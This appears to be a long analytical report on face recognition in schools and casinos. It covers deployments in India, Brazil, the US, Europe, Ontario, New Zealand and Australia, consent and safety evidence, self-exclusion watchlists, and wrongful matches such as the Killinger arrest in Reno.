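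West Bengal is moving faster. In June 2026 its school education minister, Dipak Barman, promised a face recognition machine in every government school, according to IANS's *Face recognition-based biometric attendance system soon* (2026). In late November he said biometric attendance would start in January 2027, replacing the roll call in about 69,000 state-run or state-funded schools, according to Hindustan Times' *Bengal govt schools to introduce biometric attendance from January 2027* (2026).

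Two days later, the Bengali newspaper Bartaman Patrika (2026) reported that one district was starting a trial in four schools, to check on teachers as well as pupils. If that is the main trial, the state will have about a month of results from four schools before it begins. That may be enough to reveal a faulty app, but it would show little about how well the system works over rural phone connections or with children whose photos are a year old.

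### What a test in Paraná found

The evidence from Paraná is better because outsiders have tested the state's system. Researchers at São Paulo State University tried it in a public school and reported in 2025 that its average accuracy was 91.1 percent, below the 95 percent the state's contract required. The check took two minutes on average instead of the promised 30 seconds. Poor internet connections, the pupils' positions and the quality of the phone's camera affected the results.

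In a class of 30, an accuracy of 91.1 percent means an average of two or three wrong entries per roll call. Innovatrics says that its software cuts the time for a roll call by 80 percent. If that reduces it to 30 seconds, an ordinary roll call takes two and a half minutes, and the tested system saves 30 seconds. Some teachers told Schmidt and Coelho that it was often slower than a manual roll call. In a survey by a teachers' union, eight out of ten educators considered it less effective than an ordinary roll call, though teachers who already disliked the system may have been more likely to reply.

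False absences could cost a poor family money. Bolsa Família, Brazil's main welfare payment, requires pupils over six to attend at least three-quarters of their classes. Suppose the system wrongly marks a pupil absent in 8.9 percent of the classes she attends, and nobody corrects the record. Then

recorded attendance = true attendance × 0.911

A pupil who attended every class would be recorded as attending 91 percent and stay above the limit. One who attended 80 percent would be recorded as attending 73 percent and fall below it, as would anyone whose true attendance was between 75 and about 82 percent.

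Schmidt and Coelho found no confirmed case of a family losing payments this way. Paraná's education department says that teachers check the list by eye and correct it, that using the system is optional for them, and that technical failures do not directly affect welfare. But one school counsellor described a pupil who was sitting in class while her app showed her as absent. Her teacher replied that he had used the camera and it had shown no problem. If teachers do check every name, they repeat the roll call and lose most of the time saved.

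In April 2025 a public prosecutor sued the state and its contractors, alleging that they had broken Brazil's data protection law. A judge refused to suspend the system while the case continued, finding no concrete evidence of imminent harm and noting that a replacement could cost public money. The case was still pending in March 2026.

### Lockport and New York's ban

The best-known American case involved security rather than attendance. After a series of school shootings, the Lockport City School District, near Buffalo, New York, spent $1.4 million of state technology money on Aegis, a system from the Canadian company SN Technologies. Aegis used the schools' security cameras to look for guns and for faces on a watchlist. The district switched it on in January 2020.

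The watchlist was for sex offenders, people under court orders to stay away, former staff barred from the site, and anyone else the district considered a credible threat. The district had originally wanted to include suspended pupils, but parents objected, and the state's education department allowed the system only if the database contained no pupils.

SN Technologies assured the district that its algorithm had tested well across racial groups. Documents that journalists obtained in 2020 suggested that the algorithm misidentified Black people much more often than the company had said, and that the gun detector had mistaken broom handles for guns. Districts have few ways to check such assurances, because NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, not the systems that schools install.

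In June 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the state education department on behalf of two Lockport parents, arguing that the department should not have approved the system. While the case was in court, the state legislature passed a moratorium on biometric identification in schools, which the governor signed that December. Lockport stopped using Aegis. The law also required the state's Office of Information Technology Services to study the subject.

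The office reported in August 2023 that the risks might outweigh the benefits. It cited higher rates of false matches for several groups, including women, people of colour and children. It also cited research by the Violence Project, a non-profit group, which found that 70 percent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current pupils. The office wrote that face recognition "may only offer the appearance of safer schools". The following month the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from buying or using it. She left decisions about fingerprints and other biometrics to the districts.

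The condition the state set in 2019 protected Lockport's pupils from being tracked as suspects, but it also kept the most likely attackers off the list. Adding all pupils would have solved that problem, but it would have meant tracking every child, and staff would still have had no reason to react when a pupil arrived for lessons.

### Other American states

Most states let school districts decide whether to use face recognition. One Texas district has installed it at 32 entryways, according to Privacy International. The Santa Fe district, near Houston, tried the technology after a 17-year-old pupil killed ten people at its high school in 2018.

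A 2022 Colorado law stopped schools from signing new contracts for face recognition until 2025, which gave legislators time to decide on permanent rules without committing them to a ban. A temporary bar like this is useful only if somebody studies the technology in the meantime, as New York's technology office did.

### European decisions

European regulators and courts have looked mainly at whether a school needs to scan faces. In Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, a high school used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the school board 200,000 kronor. It reasoned that schools can take attendance in less intrusive ways, and that pupils could not freely consent because the board had so much power over them. The decision did not depend on how many pupils the school scanned or whether the software worked.

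A regional government in France planned to install face recognition gates at two high schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. An administrative court in Marseille stopped both projects in February 2020. The judges found that the region had no legal authority to run such a system, that the pupils' consent was invalid, and that the region had not shown that the gates were necessary when staff could check badges instead. The badge argument is strong for an ordinary school day, but pupils can lend badges to friends, and the region could have argued that face recognition makes it harder to enter as someone else.

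The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been less strict about the technology and more concerned with how schools introduce it. After the ICO took an interest in the North Ayrshire lunch scheme, the council paused the scheme, and at least two schools elsewhere that had planned similar systems chose fingerprints instead. In January 2023, the ICO told the council that it had probably broken data protection law, but did not rule out face recognition in schools.

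The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took firmer action against Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils, issuing a formal reprimand in July 2024 but no fine. The school began taking lunch payments by face recognition in March 2023 without first making the legally required assessment of the risks to pupils' data. It sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and treated silence as agreement. Most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, but the opt-out left the decision to their parents.

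Despite these decisions, a private school in Lisbon tested Paraná's system for three months in 2023. Portugal's data protection authority announced an inquiry after Schmidt and Coelho asked about the test.

### Why a child's consent is weak

European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and consent to biometric processing must also be explicit. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools* (December 2026) explains why schools struggle to obtain freely given consent. Education is compulsory in most countries, and parents who keep a child at home can face prosecution. A family that objects may have only one school within reach, and where there are others, they often have the same owner and technology.

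A pupil also depends in smaller ways on the adults who ask for a face scan, because they mark the pupil's work, write references and deal with any trouble. North Ayrshire said that 97 percent of pupils or their parents had agreed to its scheme. That could mean that nearly everyone liked the idea or that few families felt able to refuse.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires a school to get written consent from at least one parent before it processes a child's biometric data. The school must stop if the child refuses, even if the parents have agreed, and must offer another way to use the same service. For lunch payments, refusing need not cause much inconvenience, because a pupil with a card can use the same till.

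The rule is much harder to apply to the other uses. In Paraná, pupils can now opt out "without any prejudice", according to the education department, although an earlier version of the enrolment form gave parents no way to refuse. But a teacher's photograph of the whole class includes pupils who have opted out, and the software has to find and measure each face before it can establish that one of them is not on file. With corridor cameras, it has to do the same for everyone who walks past. A watchlist would be useless if people could leave it by refusing consent. Schools that want these uses therefore need some other legal ground, such as a law that authorises them, which the French region lacked.

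In India, children cannot legally consent, and schools must inform their parents, according to Privacy International's *Telangana adopts facial recognition for taking attendance*. But a school can inform parents about a system without asking for their consent, and parents may find it hard to refuse if their child's meal could depend on the answer.

### Whether it makes schools safer

School districts in the United States have adopted face recognition mainly to defend against shootings, according to EdSurge's *Does Facial Recognition Belong in Schools?* (2024). District leaders are under heavy pressure from parents to act, and state and federal grants for security technology make it easy to buy, as Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) acknowledges while arguing against such purchases.

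Lockport's technology director, Robert LiPuma, argued for the district's system by citing the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which a former pupil killed 17 people. He said that the school would have put the gunman on its watchlist and that the system would have identified him as soon as he came in. This is probably the best example for supporters, since staff already considered the gunman dangerous and he was no longer allowed on the site.

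However, a campus monitor who knew the gunman by sight recognised him as he walked in carrying a rifle bag. The monitor radioed a colleague but did not order a lockdown, and the shooting began about two minutes later. Software could hardly have raised the alarm much sooner. The response lacked a quick decision to lock the doors, and staff would probably not have made one faster after an alert from a system that had given them false alarms all year.

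Staff have little time to respond, even when everyone acts well. If a guard needs 20 seconds to compare the camera image with the photo on file and another ten to call a lockdown, a person walking at normal speed can cover about 40 metres, enough to reach a classroom in many schools. A locked door gives staff more time than a corridor camera does, because the person is still outside when the check fails.

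Most attackers are not on any watchlist. The pupil who attacked Santa Fe High School was allowed in the building, and a face recognition door would have let him in. New York's technology office noted that the software could stop a pupil only if somebody had already noticed that the pupil was a threat. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Education Week (2023) that staff discover most plots by engaging with pupils, and he warned against using up their time on managing technology. A long watchlist of people who rarely visit the school takes up a lot of that time, because nearly all of its alerts will be false.

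No published study appears to have measured whether face recognition reduces violence or intrusions at schools. For shootings, the effect may be impossible to measure directly. Suppose, for illustration, that one school in 20,000 has a shooting by an intruder each year. If 1,000 schools installed cameras, they would expect one such shooting in 20 years even if the cameras had no effect, so a decade without one would not show that the cameras worked. The lack of a measured effect is therefore only weak evidence against the technology, but suppliers who promise fewer shootings have no data to support that promise.

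Schools could measure the more ordinary benefits. A district could count how often barred adults get into buildings before and after it installs cameras, or send in testers whose photos are on the list. An education department could compare attendance in schools that have adopted the system with attendance in similar schools that have not yet. Paraná and Karnataka both introduced it in stages, which would have made this comparison fairly easy, but neither seems to have published one. Paraná's time and accuracy figures do not show whether more children came to school.

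The most defensible security use is probably checking visitors against a short list of adults with a legal restriction, such as a parent whom a court has barred from seeing a child. EdTech Magazine (2026), which covers technology for schools, calls visitor systems that flag such people a clear gain in safety for little loss of privacy, but doubts that faster lunch queues justify scanning children's faces. A school can run the check at the reception desk, on adults asking to enter, without pointing a camera at any pupil. The check would miss a barred parent who came in through a side door, though a corridor camera would help only if someone were free to respond.

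### How monitoring affects pupils

Critics argue that constant monitoring harms pupils even when it makes no mistakes. Privacy International says that surveillance undermines the trust between pupils and staff that teaching depends on. In 2024 the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to education recommended that governments ban face recognition in schools. According to the Community Resource Hub, a University of Michigan team had already made the same recommendation in a report that focused on schools partly because the technology was not yet widespread there.

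Pupils have objected too. EdSurge interviewed Jia, a 17-year-old in New York who joined protests against the technology in 2024, and pointed out that debates about it often leave pupils out. Research mentioned in Biometric Update's *Safety, privacy professionals caution against facial recognition in US schools* found that some pupils were uncomfortable with the level of surveillance. Another concern in the research was that schools would start using safety cameras to enforce rules on attendance and on who collects a child. A school could do this with the cameras and stored faces it already had.

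Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, argue that more surveillance in schools does the most harm to marginalised pupils, including immigrants, disabled pupils and pupils of colour, because it exposes them to more discipline and contact with the police. Ray and Boitey, in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, add that American schools often adopt monitoring tools without evidence that they are reliable, and that the tools are concentrated in poorer schools and schools with more minority pupils.

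This evidence is suggestive, but most of it concerns school surveillance in general, including software that scans pupils' messages, and little of it isolates the effect of face recognition. Schools with more cameras may also have already had more disciplinary trouble. Researchers would need to study different uses of face recognition separately, because a child who pays for lunch by face once a day may hardly notice it, while a child whom corridor cameras can track between lessons might behave quite differently.

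## Face recognition in casinos

Casinos adopted face recognition early because they already had cameras covering their floors, staff monitoring them around the clock, and lists of people they wanted to keep out. A cheat who has won at one casino will probably try another. In many places the law also requires casinos to turn away certain people, including gamblers who have asked to be barred (self-exclusion).

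### From photo books to a shared database

From the late 1960s the detective agency Griffin Investigations sold Las Vegas casinos books of photos of suspected cheats. Guards had to memorise the faces or leaf through the pages while the suspect was still at the table. The books later included people who were merely good at blackjack, and the agency filed for bankruptcy in 2005 after two professional gamblers won a defamation case against it.

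In 1994, Bally's in Las Vegas installed a rudimentary face recognition system, generally considered the first in a casino (Selwyn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Facing up to Problem Gambling*). By the mid-2000s, about 160 North American casinos could search a shared collection of more than 2,500 people casinos considered a threat.

The most detailed account of early use comes from Ontario. In January 2001, newspapers reported that the provincial police were secretly scanning every casino customer. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner investigated and found that they were not (*The Use of Biometric Face Recognition Technology in Ontario Casinos*, 2001). Since May 2000, officers at eight casinos had used the software only on customers they already suspected of cheating. An officer froze the video, made a template of the suspect's face and searched two galleries. One held about 800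 known and suspected cheats from across North America, supplied by the American company Biometrica Systems, and the other was the local police team's own list. The eight police lists together held fewer than 200 faces, or about five for every million customers.

A match is much more likely to be correct when officers search only people they already have reason to suspect. In the earlier casino example, scanning all 10,000 visitors at the higher false match rate (FMR) produced about 100 false matches for every four or five correct ones. If officers used the same list and software to search only 100 suspects, ten of whom were on the list, they would get about nine correct matches and one false match.

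Casinos have nonetheless moved towards scanning everyone. The software of 2001 described a face by the spatial relationships between its parts and would have made far more errors than are assumed in this example. Neural networks and cheap high-definition cameras made it practical to check every face at the door. The change was recent. According to a 2015 review cited by Selwyn and colleagues, it was still doubtful that face recognition was the best way to spot self-excluded gamblers.

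### Who goes on the list

A casino watchlist can mix people who have committed crimes with people who have done nothing wrong. Cheats break the law, for example by marking cards or adding chips to a bet after seeing the result. The evidence against people listed as cheats ranges from suspicion to a conviction. Ontario's police lists included people under investigation as well as convicted people.

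Card counters in blackjack track which cards have left the deck and bet more when the remaining cards favour the player, which gives a skilled player a small advantage. Counting is generally legal if done mentally, but casinos in most places may refuse to deal to counters or ban them from the premises. New Jersey is an exception, because its supreme court ruled in 1982 that a casino could not exclude counters without a rule from the state regulator. The only evidence that someone is counting is usually the casino's own view of how he plays, and a lucky amateur who varies his bets could look similar.

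Casinos also list people they have "trespassed", meaning told not to return, perhaps after a fight or a theft. Coming back can then be an offence.

Self-excluded gamblers put themselves on the list by signing an agreement. It lets the scheme pass their details and photo to the venues it covers, and it waives their right to sue a venue that fails to stop them. Their entries are also the most reliable, because their identities are known and their photos are posed, whereas a picture of a suspected cheat may be a frame from a ceiling camera.

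In some places, relatives or the police can add people to exclusion lists. South Australia allows third parties to have a gambler barred. New South Wales plans to let family members, friends and police apply to a court or the state's gaming authority for a ban, according to Liquor & Gaming NSW, the state regulator.

### Sharing an entry and removing it

In 2001, a Las Vegas casino that expelled someone for alleged cheating could alert other casinos through Biometrica's online network. Ontario's police sometimes received these alerts but did not send their own face scans to other jurisdictions. Sharing alerts can stop a cheat from moving on to another casino, but one pit manager's mistake can also get an innocent player turned away from casinos across the city.

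Under their rules, Ontario's police deleted a customer's face scan if an investigation cleared him or a court acquitted him. If a court convicted him and banned him from the province's casinos, the police could send his scan to their teams at the other casinos. These rules covered only the police lists, not the 800 faces that Biometrica supplied.

Removing a person's entry is easier when there is a single central list. In South Australia, each venue's system must connect to a database of barred people held by the regulator, so a correction there should reach every venue. If 160 casinos each keep a copy, somebody has to make sure they all delete the entry.

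### From the alert to the gaming floor

When the software finds a match, it sends an alert to security staff or a device carried by floor staff. An employee compares the live image with the photo on file, finds the customer and, ideally, asks for identification. New Zealand venues were already working this way in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition software used to bar problem gamblers*. If the match is correct, staff ask the person to leave.

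An identity document settles most cases quickly, but only if staff believe it. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* that police arrested Jason Killinger after a face recognition match at the Peppermill casino in Reno.

### Cheating and theft

There is little public evidence on whether face recognition reduces cheating. Casinos have no obvious reason to publish how many cheats they catch, and Ontario's 2001 investigation examined privacy rather than effectiveness. The case for the technology rests mostly on the plausible argument that professional cheats move between casinos, so a shared list should catch some of them.

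Biometric Update's *Casinos Down Under deploy facial recognition tech to spot offenders, problem gamblers* reports that the Star casino in Sydney decided to install face recognition after a croupier tried to hide a $5,000 chip in his sock. The cameras above his table caught him without face recognition, which would not have helped because the casino already knew who he was and had no reason to put him on a watchlist. It could help identify a known thief who returns as a customer or applies for a job under another name.

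Deterring cheats may matter more than catching them. Ontario's gambling regulator objected to signs announcing the face recognition software because small-time cheats did not know about it. The privacy commissioner replied that a sign might persuade them not to try. The commissioner's argument seems better, at least for casinos that would rather reduce cheating than make more arrests.

### Recognising valued customers

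The Star also planned to use its cameras to greet regular customers by name and tell them that their favourite drink was waiting. Grother told the gambling news service Vixio that many Las Vegas casinos were looking for high-rollers as well as card sharks (*Big Brother Hovers Over Casinos With Facial Recognition Technology*). Wesley Mission (2023), an Australian charity that provides gambling counselling, says venues also use the technology to build more detailed profiles of customers.

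Using face recognition to identify valued customers conflicts with using it to enforce self-exclusion. Casinos value a customer who loses a lot of money every week, but that person may need to stop gambling. A venue could use the same cameras and software to turn them away or invite them in, depending only on which list they are on. Some jurisdictions have responded by banning one of the two uses.

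### Ontario's encrypted list

Self-exclusion is the use of face recognition that most plausibly benefits the person being scanned, because the gambler has asked for help in staying away. Guards in Ontario used to try to remember the faces of self-excluded gamblers from photos. In 2011 the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG), a public body, began to introduce face recognition at its 27 casinos and slot-machine sites. More than 15,000 people were on the self-exclusion list, and the cameras scanned everyone who entered.

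Ann Cavoukian, then the province's privacy commissioner, backed the system because the list used biometric encryption. This technique ties a digital key to a person's face, so that the face itself is needed to unlock the stored record. A simplified version works as follows. The system turns the gambler's face into a string of bits, x, and chooses a secret code, c. It stores only the combination

h = c ⊕ x

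where ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. When a visitor arrives with face x′, the system calculates h ⊕ x′. If x′ is close to x, the result is c with a few wrong bits, which the system can correct.

For example, suppose the secret is a single 1, written five times as 11111 to allow for errors, and the gambler's face gives 01101. The stored string is 10010. On the gambler's next visit, the camera reads the face slightly differently, as 01001, and the calculation gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the system recovers the secret. A stranger whose face gives 10110 would produce 00100, which is mostly 0, so the system would recover the wrong secret. Real systems use much longer strings, so that a stranger is unlikely to succeed by luck.

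According to IT World Canada, anyone who copied the Ontario database would see strings of letters and numbers instead of faces. OLG said the system automatically deleted the image of anyone it did not recognise (IAPP, *OLG says gambling program will protect privacy*, 2011). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later described the scheme as "opt-in" (2012). Only the list was opt-in, because the cameras also scanned the faces of customers who had never signed up.

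The encryption protected only one database, and the casinos held other information about these gamblers. After a hack at Casino Rama, north of Toronto, the Ontario Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Complaint Report* found that OLG had lacked reasonable contracts and oversight to protect the personal information of the casino's customers or of people registered for self-exclusion.

Longer lists also produce more false alarms. With 15,000 people on file and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would have about 150 false alarms a day. A province-wide list is more useful to gamblers, who would otherwise go to another casino, but it needs either very good software or a strict threshold that misses more of the people on it.

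Biometric Update's *Tender* reports that in March 2026 OLG began looking for a replacement that would cover casinos, charity gaming halls and its online gambling. OLG asked suppliers for their error rates "in real world gaming conditions", independent test results, and their performance across demographic groups. These are the right questions, and OLG would help other gambling authorities by publishing the answers.

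### New Zealand's voluntary rollout

In 2013, New Zealand's gambling regulator, the Department of Internal Affairs, urged caution about a trial in a Hamilton pub, according to *Caution urged regarding the use of facial recognition technology*. By 2018, 15 venues in the country used face recognition. Each system cost between US$13,500 and US$20,000, about as much as a new gaming machine.

The New Zealand Community Trust, which runs gaming machines in pubs, installed face recognition in all six of its Gisborne venues. Its chief executive, Mike Knell, acknowledged that relatively few gamblers were excluded and that the costs were high, according to ChannelLife's *Facial recognition helps problem pokies players say no*. An industry association later counted 148 systems, on which operators had spent $3.5 million, and asked the government to help pay for them from a gambling levy. The Ministry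 of Health declined, Focus Gaming News reports.

The casino company SkyCity uses a face recognition system from the New Zealand developer Torutek at its casinos in Auckland, Hamilton and Queenstown. The system looks for people on a list, so it doesn't help a customer who is in trouble but has never been barred. New Zealand's gambling authorities considered suspending SkyCity's licence over an allegation, unrelated to the system, that its Auckland casino had let one customer gamble for very long sessions between August 2017 and February 2021.

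### South Australia's requirement

South Australia has gone furthest in making face recognition compulsory. Under rules introduced in December 2020, venues licensed for 30 or more gaming machines must have it in their gaming rooms if any machine accepts banknotes. The state regulator, Consumer and Business Services (2020), announced the requirement along with permission for machines to accept banknotes.

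Face recognition and gambling machines that take banknotes were part of a political bargain. The hotel industry had asked for the machines, which made it easier for gamblers to spend. Politicians were under pressure after the suicide of a gambler who had played for 13 hours, and they added face recognition as a protection, which made it harder for barred people to play. Selwyn and colleagues interviewed officials, suppliers, venue staff and self-excluded gamblers, and visited six venues. One elected member told them that the existing barring scheme was "extraordinarily useless".

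Venues can install only face recognition systems that Consumer and Business Services has evaluated and approved, and they must display a notice at each entrance to the gaming area. The Adelaide casino must keep its system on whenever gambling is possible. It may not use the data to encourage gambling or for loyalty programmes.

South Australia has published the largest figures on this use of face recognition. An official answer in the Parliament of South Australia's *Adelaide Casino* (2024) gives totals of 256 venues, more than 817 million face scans and more than 33,000 possible matches with barred people. Biometric Update's *Vix Vizion takes market lead as facial recognition deployed for gambling* gives an earlier count of 50 million scans and 1,700 possible matches.

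The 817 million scans amount to more than 400 for every resident of the state, so the cameras must have scanned the same customers repeatedly, and the total is a poor measure of how many people visited. Alerts rose almost twentyfold between the two counts, but the rate changed little, from one alert per 29,000 scans to one per 25,000. Most of the rise therefore came from more scanning, and it is not evidence that the system improved or that more barred people were trying to play.

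The state also did not report how many alerts were correct. A trial in New Zealand supermarkets, which looked for people the shops had listed as troublemakers, gives a rough comparison. Staff confirmed 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts, or 69 percent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. If the same share applied in South Australia, about 10,000 of the 33,000 alerts would have been false. The real number could be quite different, because the lists, cameras and software differ. Inspectors check that cameras are well placed and that the systems detect people, but the law prevents them from disclosing their findings.

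Suppliers publish more impressive numbers. SAFR, whose system the state has approved, claims an accuracy above 99.8 percent for all races, according to Biometric Update's *SAFR face biometrics deployed to support gambling safety program in South Australia*. If that meant 0.2 percent of visitors set off a false alarm, a pub with 300 gaming customers a day would have about four false alarms a week. The average South Australian venue has had less than one alert a week, including correct ones. The figure probably measures something else, perhaps how often the system compares pairs of photos correctly, and a publican can't use it to work out how many barred gamblers the system will miss.

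Selwyn and colleagues found that early promises of a simple, efficient fix gave way to concerns about inconsistency, inefficiency and uncertainty. They call their evidence exploratory, and ten interviews with staff at six venues can't show how well the software works at the other 250. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing the software with staff working from memory, which would show whether the software does better.

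### New South Wales: from voluntary code to mandate

New South Wales has around 87,000 gaming machines in about 2,100 hotels and clubs. When a minister proposed measures including face recognition in 2020, the industry objected to the cost, the red tape and the invasion of privacy. Two years later, industry associations announced that they would introduce the technology across the state. Wesley Mission and the Alliance for Gambling Reform point out in their *Submission to NSW Government consultation on facial recognition technology* (2025) that the associations had published no independent trials, although the industry had insisted on trials before accepting cashless gambling.

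A voluntary code took effect on 18 March 2026. Venues that follow it must immediately discard the images and templates of customers who don't match anyone on the exclusion list. They may not use face data for marketing, even if the customer agrees, or link the system to sign-in records or payments. Three clubs had reportedly used the technology partly to spot high-value customers, according to iTnews' *NSW mandates facial recognition in gaming reform package*. Breaking the code is not an offence, and the state doesn't approve systems in advance. Instead, suppliers sign a declaration that their systems meet the technical requirements, including NIST benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't test the cameras or lighting in a particular pub.

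In August 2026 the government announced that face recognition would become compulsory at the entrance to gaming rooms in 2028. It will be linked to a single statewide exclusion register, replacing the current patchwork of agreements with individual venues. The package also bans VIP programmes linked to gaming, according to Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*. Australia's privacy regulator had already urged caution and described a "high bar" for using face recognition, MLex's *Australian state plans mandatory facial-recognition for problem gamblers* (2026) reports.

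Elsewhere in Australia, Queensland's 2025 legislation allows venues to use face recognition but does not require it. Victoria relies on exclusion schemes run by industry bodies and has postponed a trial of gaming cards.

### Does it reduce gambling harm?

The software can help only if staff respond. The share of a barred gambler's visits that a venue stops is

share stopped = d × r

where d is the share of visits that the software detects and r is the share of those alerts on which staff act. If the software detects 80 percent and staff act on half, the venue stops 40 percent. Better software that detects 95 percent would raise this only to about 48 percent, but staff who acted on nine alerts in ten would raise it to 72 percent.

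Wesley Mission and the Alliance for Gambling Reform doubt that staff will act more often than they do now, since a venue that turns away a gambler loses money. This is a serious weakness, and Liquor & Gaming NSW acknowledges in *Laws that help minimise gambling harm* that excluded gamblers often get into venues easily. But the cameras could make negligence easier to prove, because it is harder for a manager to claim that nobody recognised a customer when the system has logged an alert. Inspectors could compare those logs with the register in which venues must record incidents, and fine venues that repeatedly ignore alerts.

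The campaigners' other main objection is that venues would scan every customer to find a very small number of people, most of whom have already been harmed. About 4 percent of adults in New South Wales gamble at moderate or high risk, and only a small share of them exclude themselves. Supporters reply that the venue discards everyone else's data, and that most people on the self-exclusion list want the help. According to Selwyn and colleagues, surveys since the mid-2000s have found that most self-excluded gamblers support the technology. These surveys are good evidence that the scheme serves those gamblers, but they can't show that other customers accept being scanned to help them.

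Critics would rather tie gambling to a personal account or card. The system would disable the account of anyone who excluded himself, without relying on cameras or alert staff. The Independent Panel on Gaming Reform's *Roadmap for Gaming Reform*, commissioned by the New South Wales government, agreed that an account system linked to the register could stop excluded people from playing. It would be more effective than a camera if every player had to use it, because machines would not start for an excluded gambler. But the government intends to let each venue decide whether to use accounts and to let people keep using cash, so an excluded gambler could still play anonymously unless a camera or an employee identified him.

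Accounts also intrude on privacy. The panel expected the system to record each player's transactions, wins, losses and times of play, which reveals far more about a regular gambler than a face scan that the venue deletes. Accounts are also expensive. Crown Melbourne reportedly spent over $20 million on compulsory cards for its 2,628 machines, or about $7,600 each. At that price, cards for the 87,000 machines in New South Wales would cost about $660 million. Face recognition at 2,100 venues would cost about NZ$50 million at the average price New Zealand operators paid. These are crude estimates, since a large club needs more cameras than a small pub and a bigger order might lower the price per machine, but the difference may help to explain why the industry came to accept cameras.

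## What happens to people who are wrongly matched

A false match harms someone only when somebody acts on it. In a casino, the alert usually goes to a surveillance operator, then to a guard on the floor, and sometimes to a police officer and a court. Any of them could catch the mistake, but in the documented cases they usually didn't, because each trusted the previous step instead of checking new evidence.

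### From the alert to the arrest

The similarity score measures only how alike two pictures are. If the screen shows it as a percentage, an operator can easily misread "99.9%" as a one in 1,000 chance of error. In the earlier example of a casino with 1,000 people on its list, about two-thirds of the alerts were false even with good software, and any of them could have had a score that high. Raising the threshold removes weak matches, but not false matches to visitors who closely resemble someone on the list.

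Next, a guard compares the live image with the photo on file. The Australian passport officers described earlier accepted 14 percent of the wrong faces. At that rate, guards would accept one or two of every ten false alarms. They will probably do worse, because the software picks the face on the list most like the visitor's. If they accepted half, five of the ten would go on to the next stage. The guard also knows that the software has declared a match, and may go along with it. A casino could measure how often guards do this by mixing known false alarms into their queue.

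An identity document should then settle the question, but it can't if the guard is so sure of the match that he assumes a licence in another name is fake. Showing more documents then makes the visitor look like a better-prepared fraudster.

When police officers hear about a match second-hand, they may not learn how uncertain it is. Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who spent six months in jail. After a series of fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized"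 her.

A judge has to approve a warrant but knows only what the detective puts in the application. According to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and other groups, a detective knew that a face recognition match was only an investigative lead but applied for a search warrant without mentioning face recognition.

### Jason Killinger at the Peppermill

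Jason Killinger went through most of these steps in one night. His lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, describes the events in the *Killinger v. Jager Complaint* (2025). The complaint is one side's account, but the police officer's body camera recorded much of what it describes.

Killinger, a UPS lorry driver, arrived at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, at about 11:30 p.m. on 16 September 2023. He was a regular and gave the dealer at the craps table his player's card. At about 3 a.m. he cashed in his chips and stopped at a blackjack machine on his way out. A guard greeted him as Mike and asked for identification. Killinger showed his driving licence, and the guard apologised and left.

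The check had worked, but moments later other guards surrounded Killinger, handcuffed him and took him to the security office. The software had matched him with a man the complaint calls M.E., whom the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises.

Killinger's licence was a "Real ID", which Nevada issues only to people who prove their identity with documents such as a passport or birth certificate. He also had a debit card and his Peppermill player's card in his pocket. His car contained a UPS pay stub, his registration and insurance papers, a union card, a medical card for his job and player's cards from other casinos. All of them were in his name.

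Richard Jager, the Reno police officer who came, looked at the licence but not at the rest. M.E. was five years older than Killinger and 50 pounds lighter, and his licence gave a different height, eye colour, address and signature. Police records showed that both men's licences were valid and that neither man had been arrested. Jager told his supervisor that the software had made a "100% match", though CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer* gives the figure as 99.9 percent. Jager concluded that one man was using two identities, and suggested that Killinger had a contact at the agency that issues licences.

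The base rate makes this theory very unlikely. In the illustrative casino, 4.5 alerts a day were right for every ten that were wrong. Someone who triggers a false alarm will nearly always carry a valid licence in another name, because it is his own. Suppose that one in 100 barred people who come back also has one, which is generous for a man barred for falling asleep. Then

odds that the match is right = (4.5 / 10) × (0.01 / 1) = 0.0045

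or about one chance in 220. Even if 99 of every 100 alerts at the Peppermill were right, the licence would have cut the chance to about evens.

Jager arrested Killinger as a "John Doe", an unidentified person, so that the jail could check his fingerprints. Jager said he would have issued only a citation if Killinger had admitted to being M.E., so Killinger was worse off for telling the truth. The fingerprints proved Killinger's identity, but the trespass case continued under his own name until a court dismissed it. Reports of how long he was detained range from four hours (This Is Reno, 2026) to half a day (Our Town Reno, *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*). The Our Town Reno report also mentions shoulder pain and bruises.

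### The claims against the casino, the officer and the city

Killinger sued the casino, which settled for an undisclosed sum before trial. In July 2025 he sued Jager. The city's lawyer, Alice Herbolsheimer, argued in the officer's defence that people obtain genuine-looking licences by fraud, and that someone with one fake document will often have others. That is true, but the same reasoning would let an officer dismiss any proof of identity. Forgery also couldn't easily account for the physical differences, such as height.

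In pretrial testimony, Jager apologised and said he had received no training in face recognition, according to This Is Reno. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. He has since had training and said he would now decide differently. A Reno detective testified that she was ordered not to write a report after she concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database.

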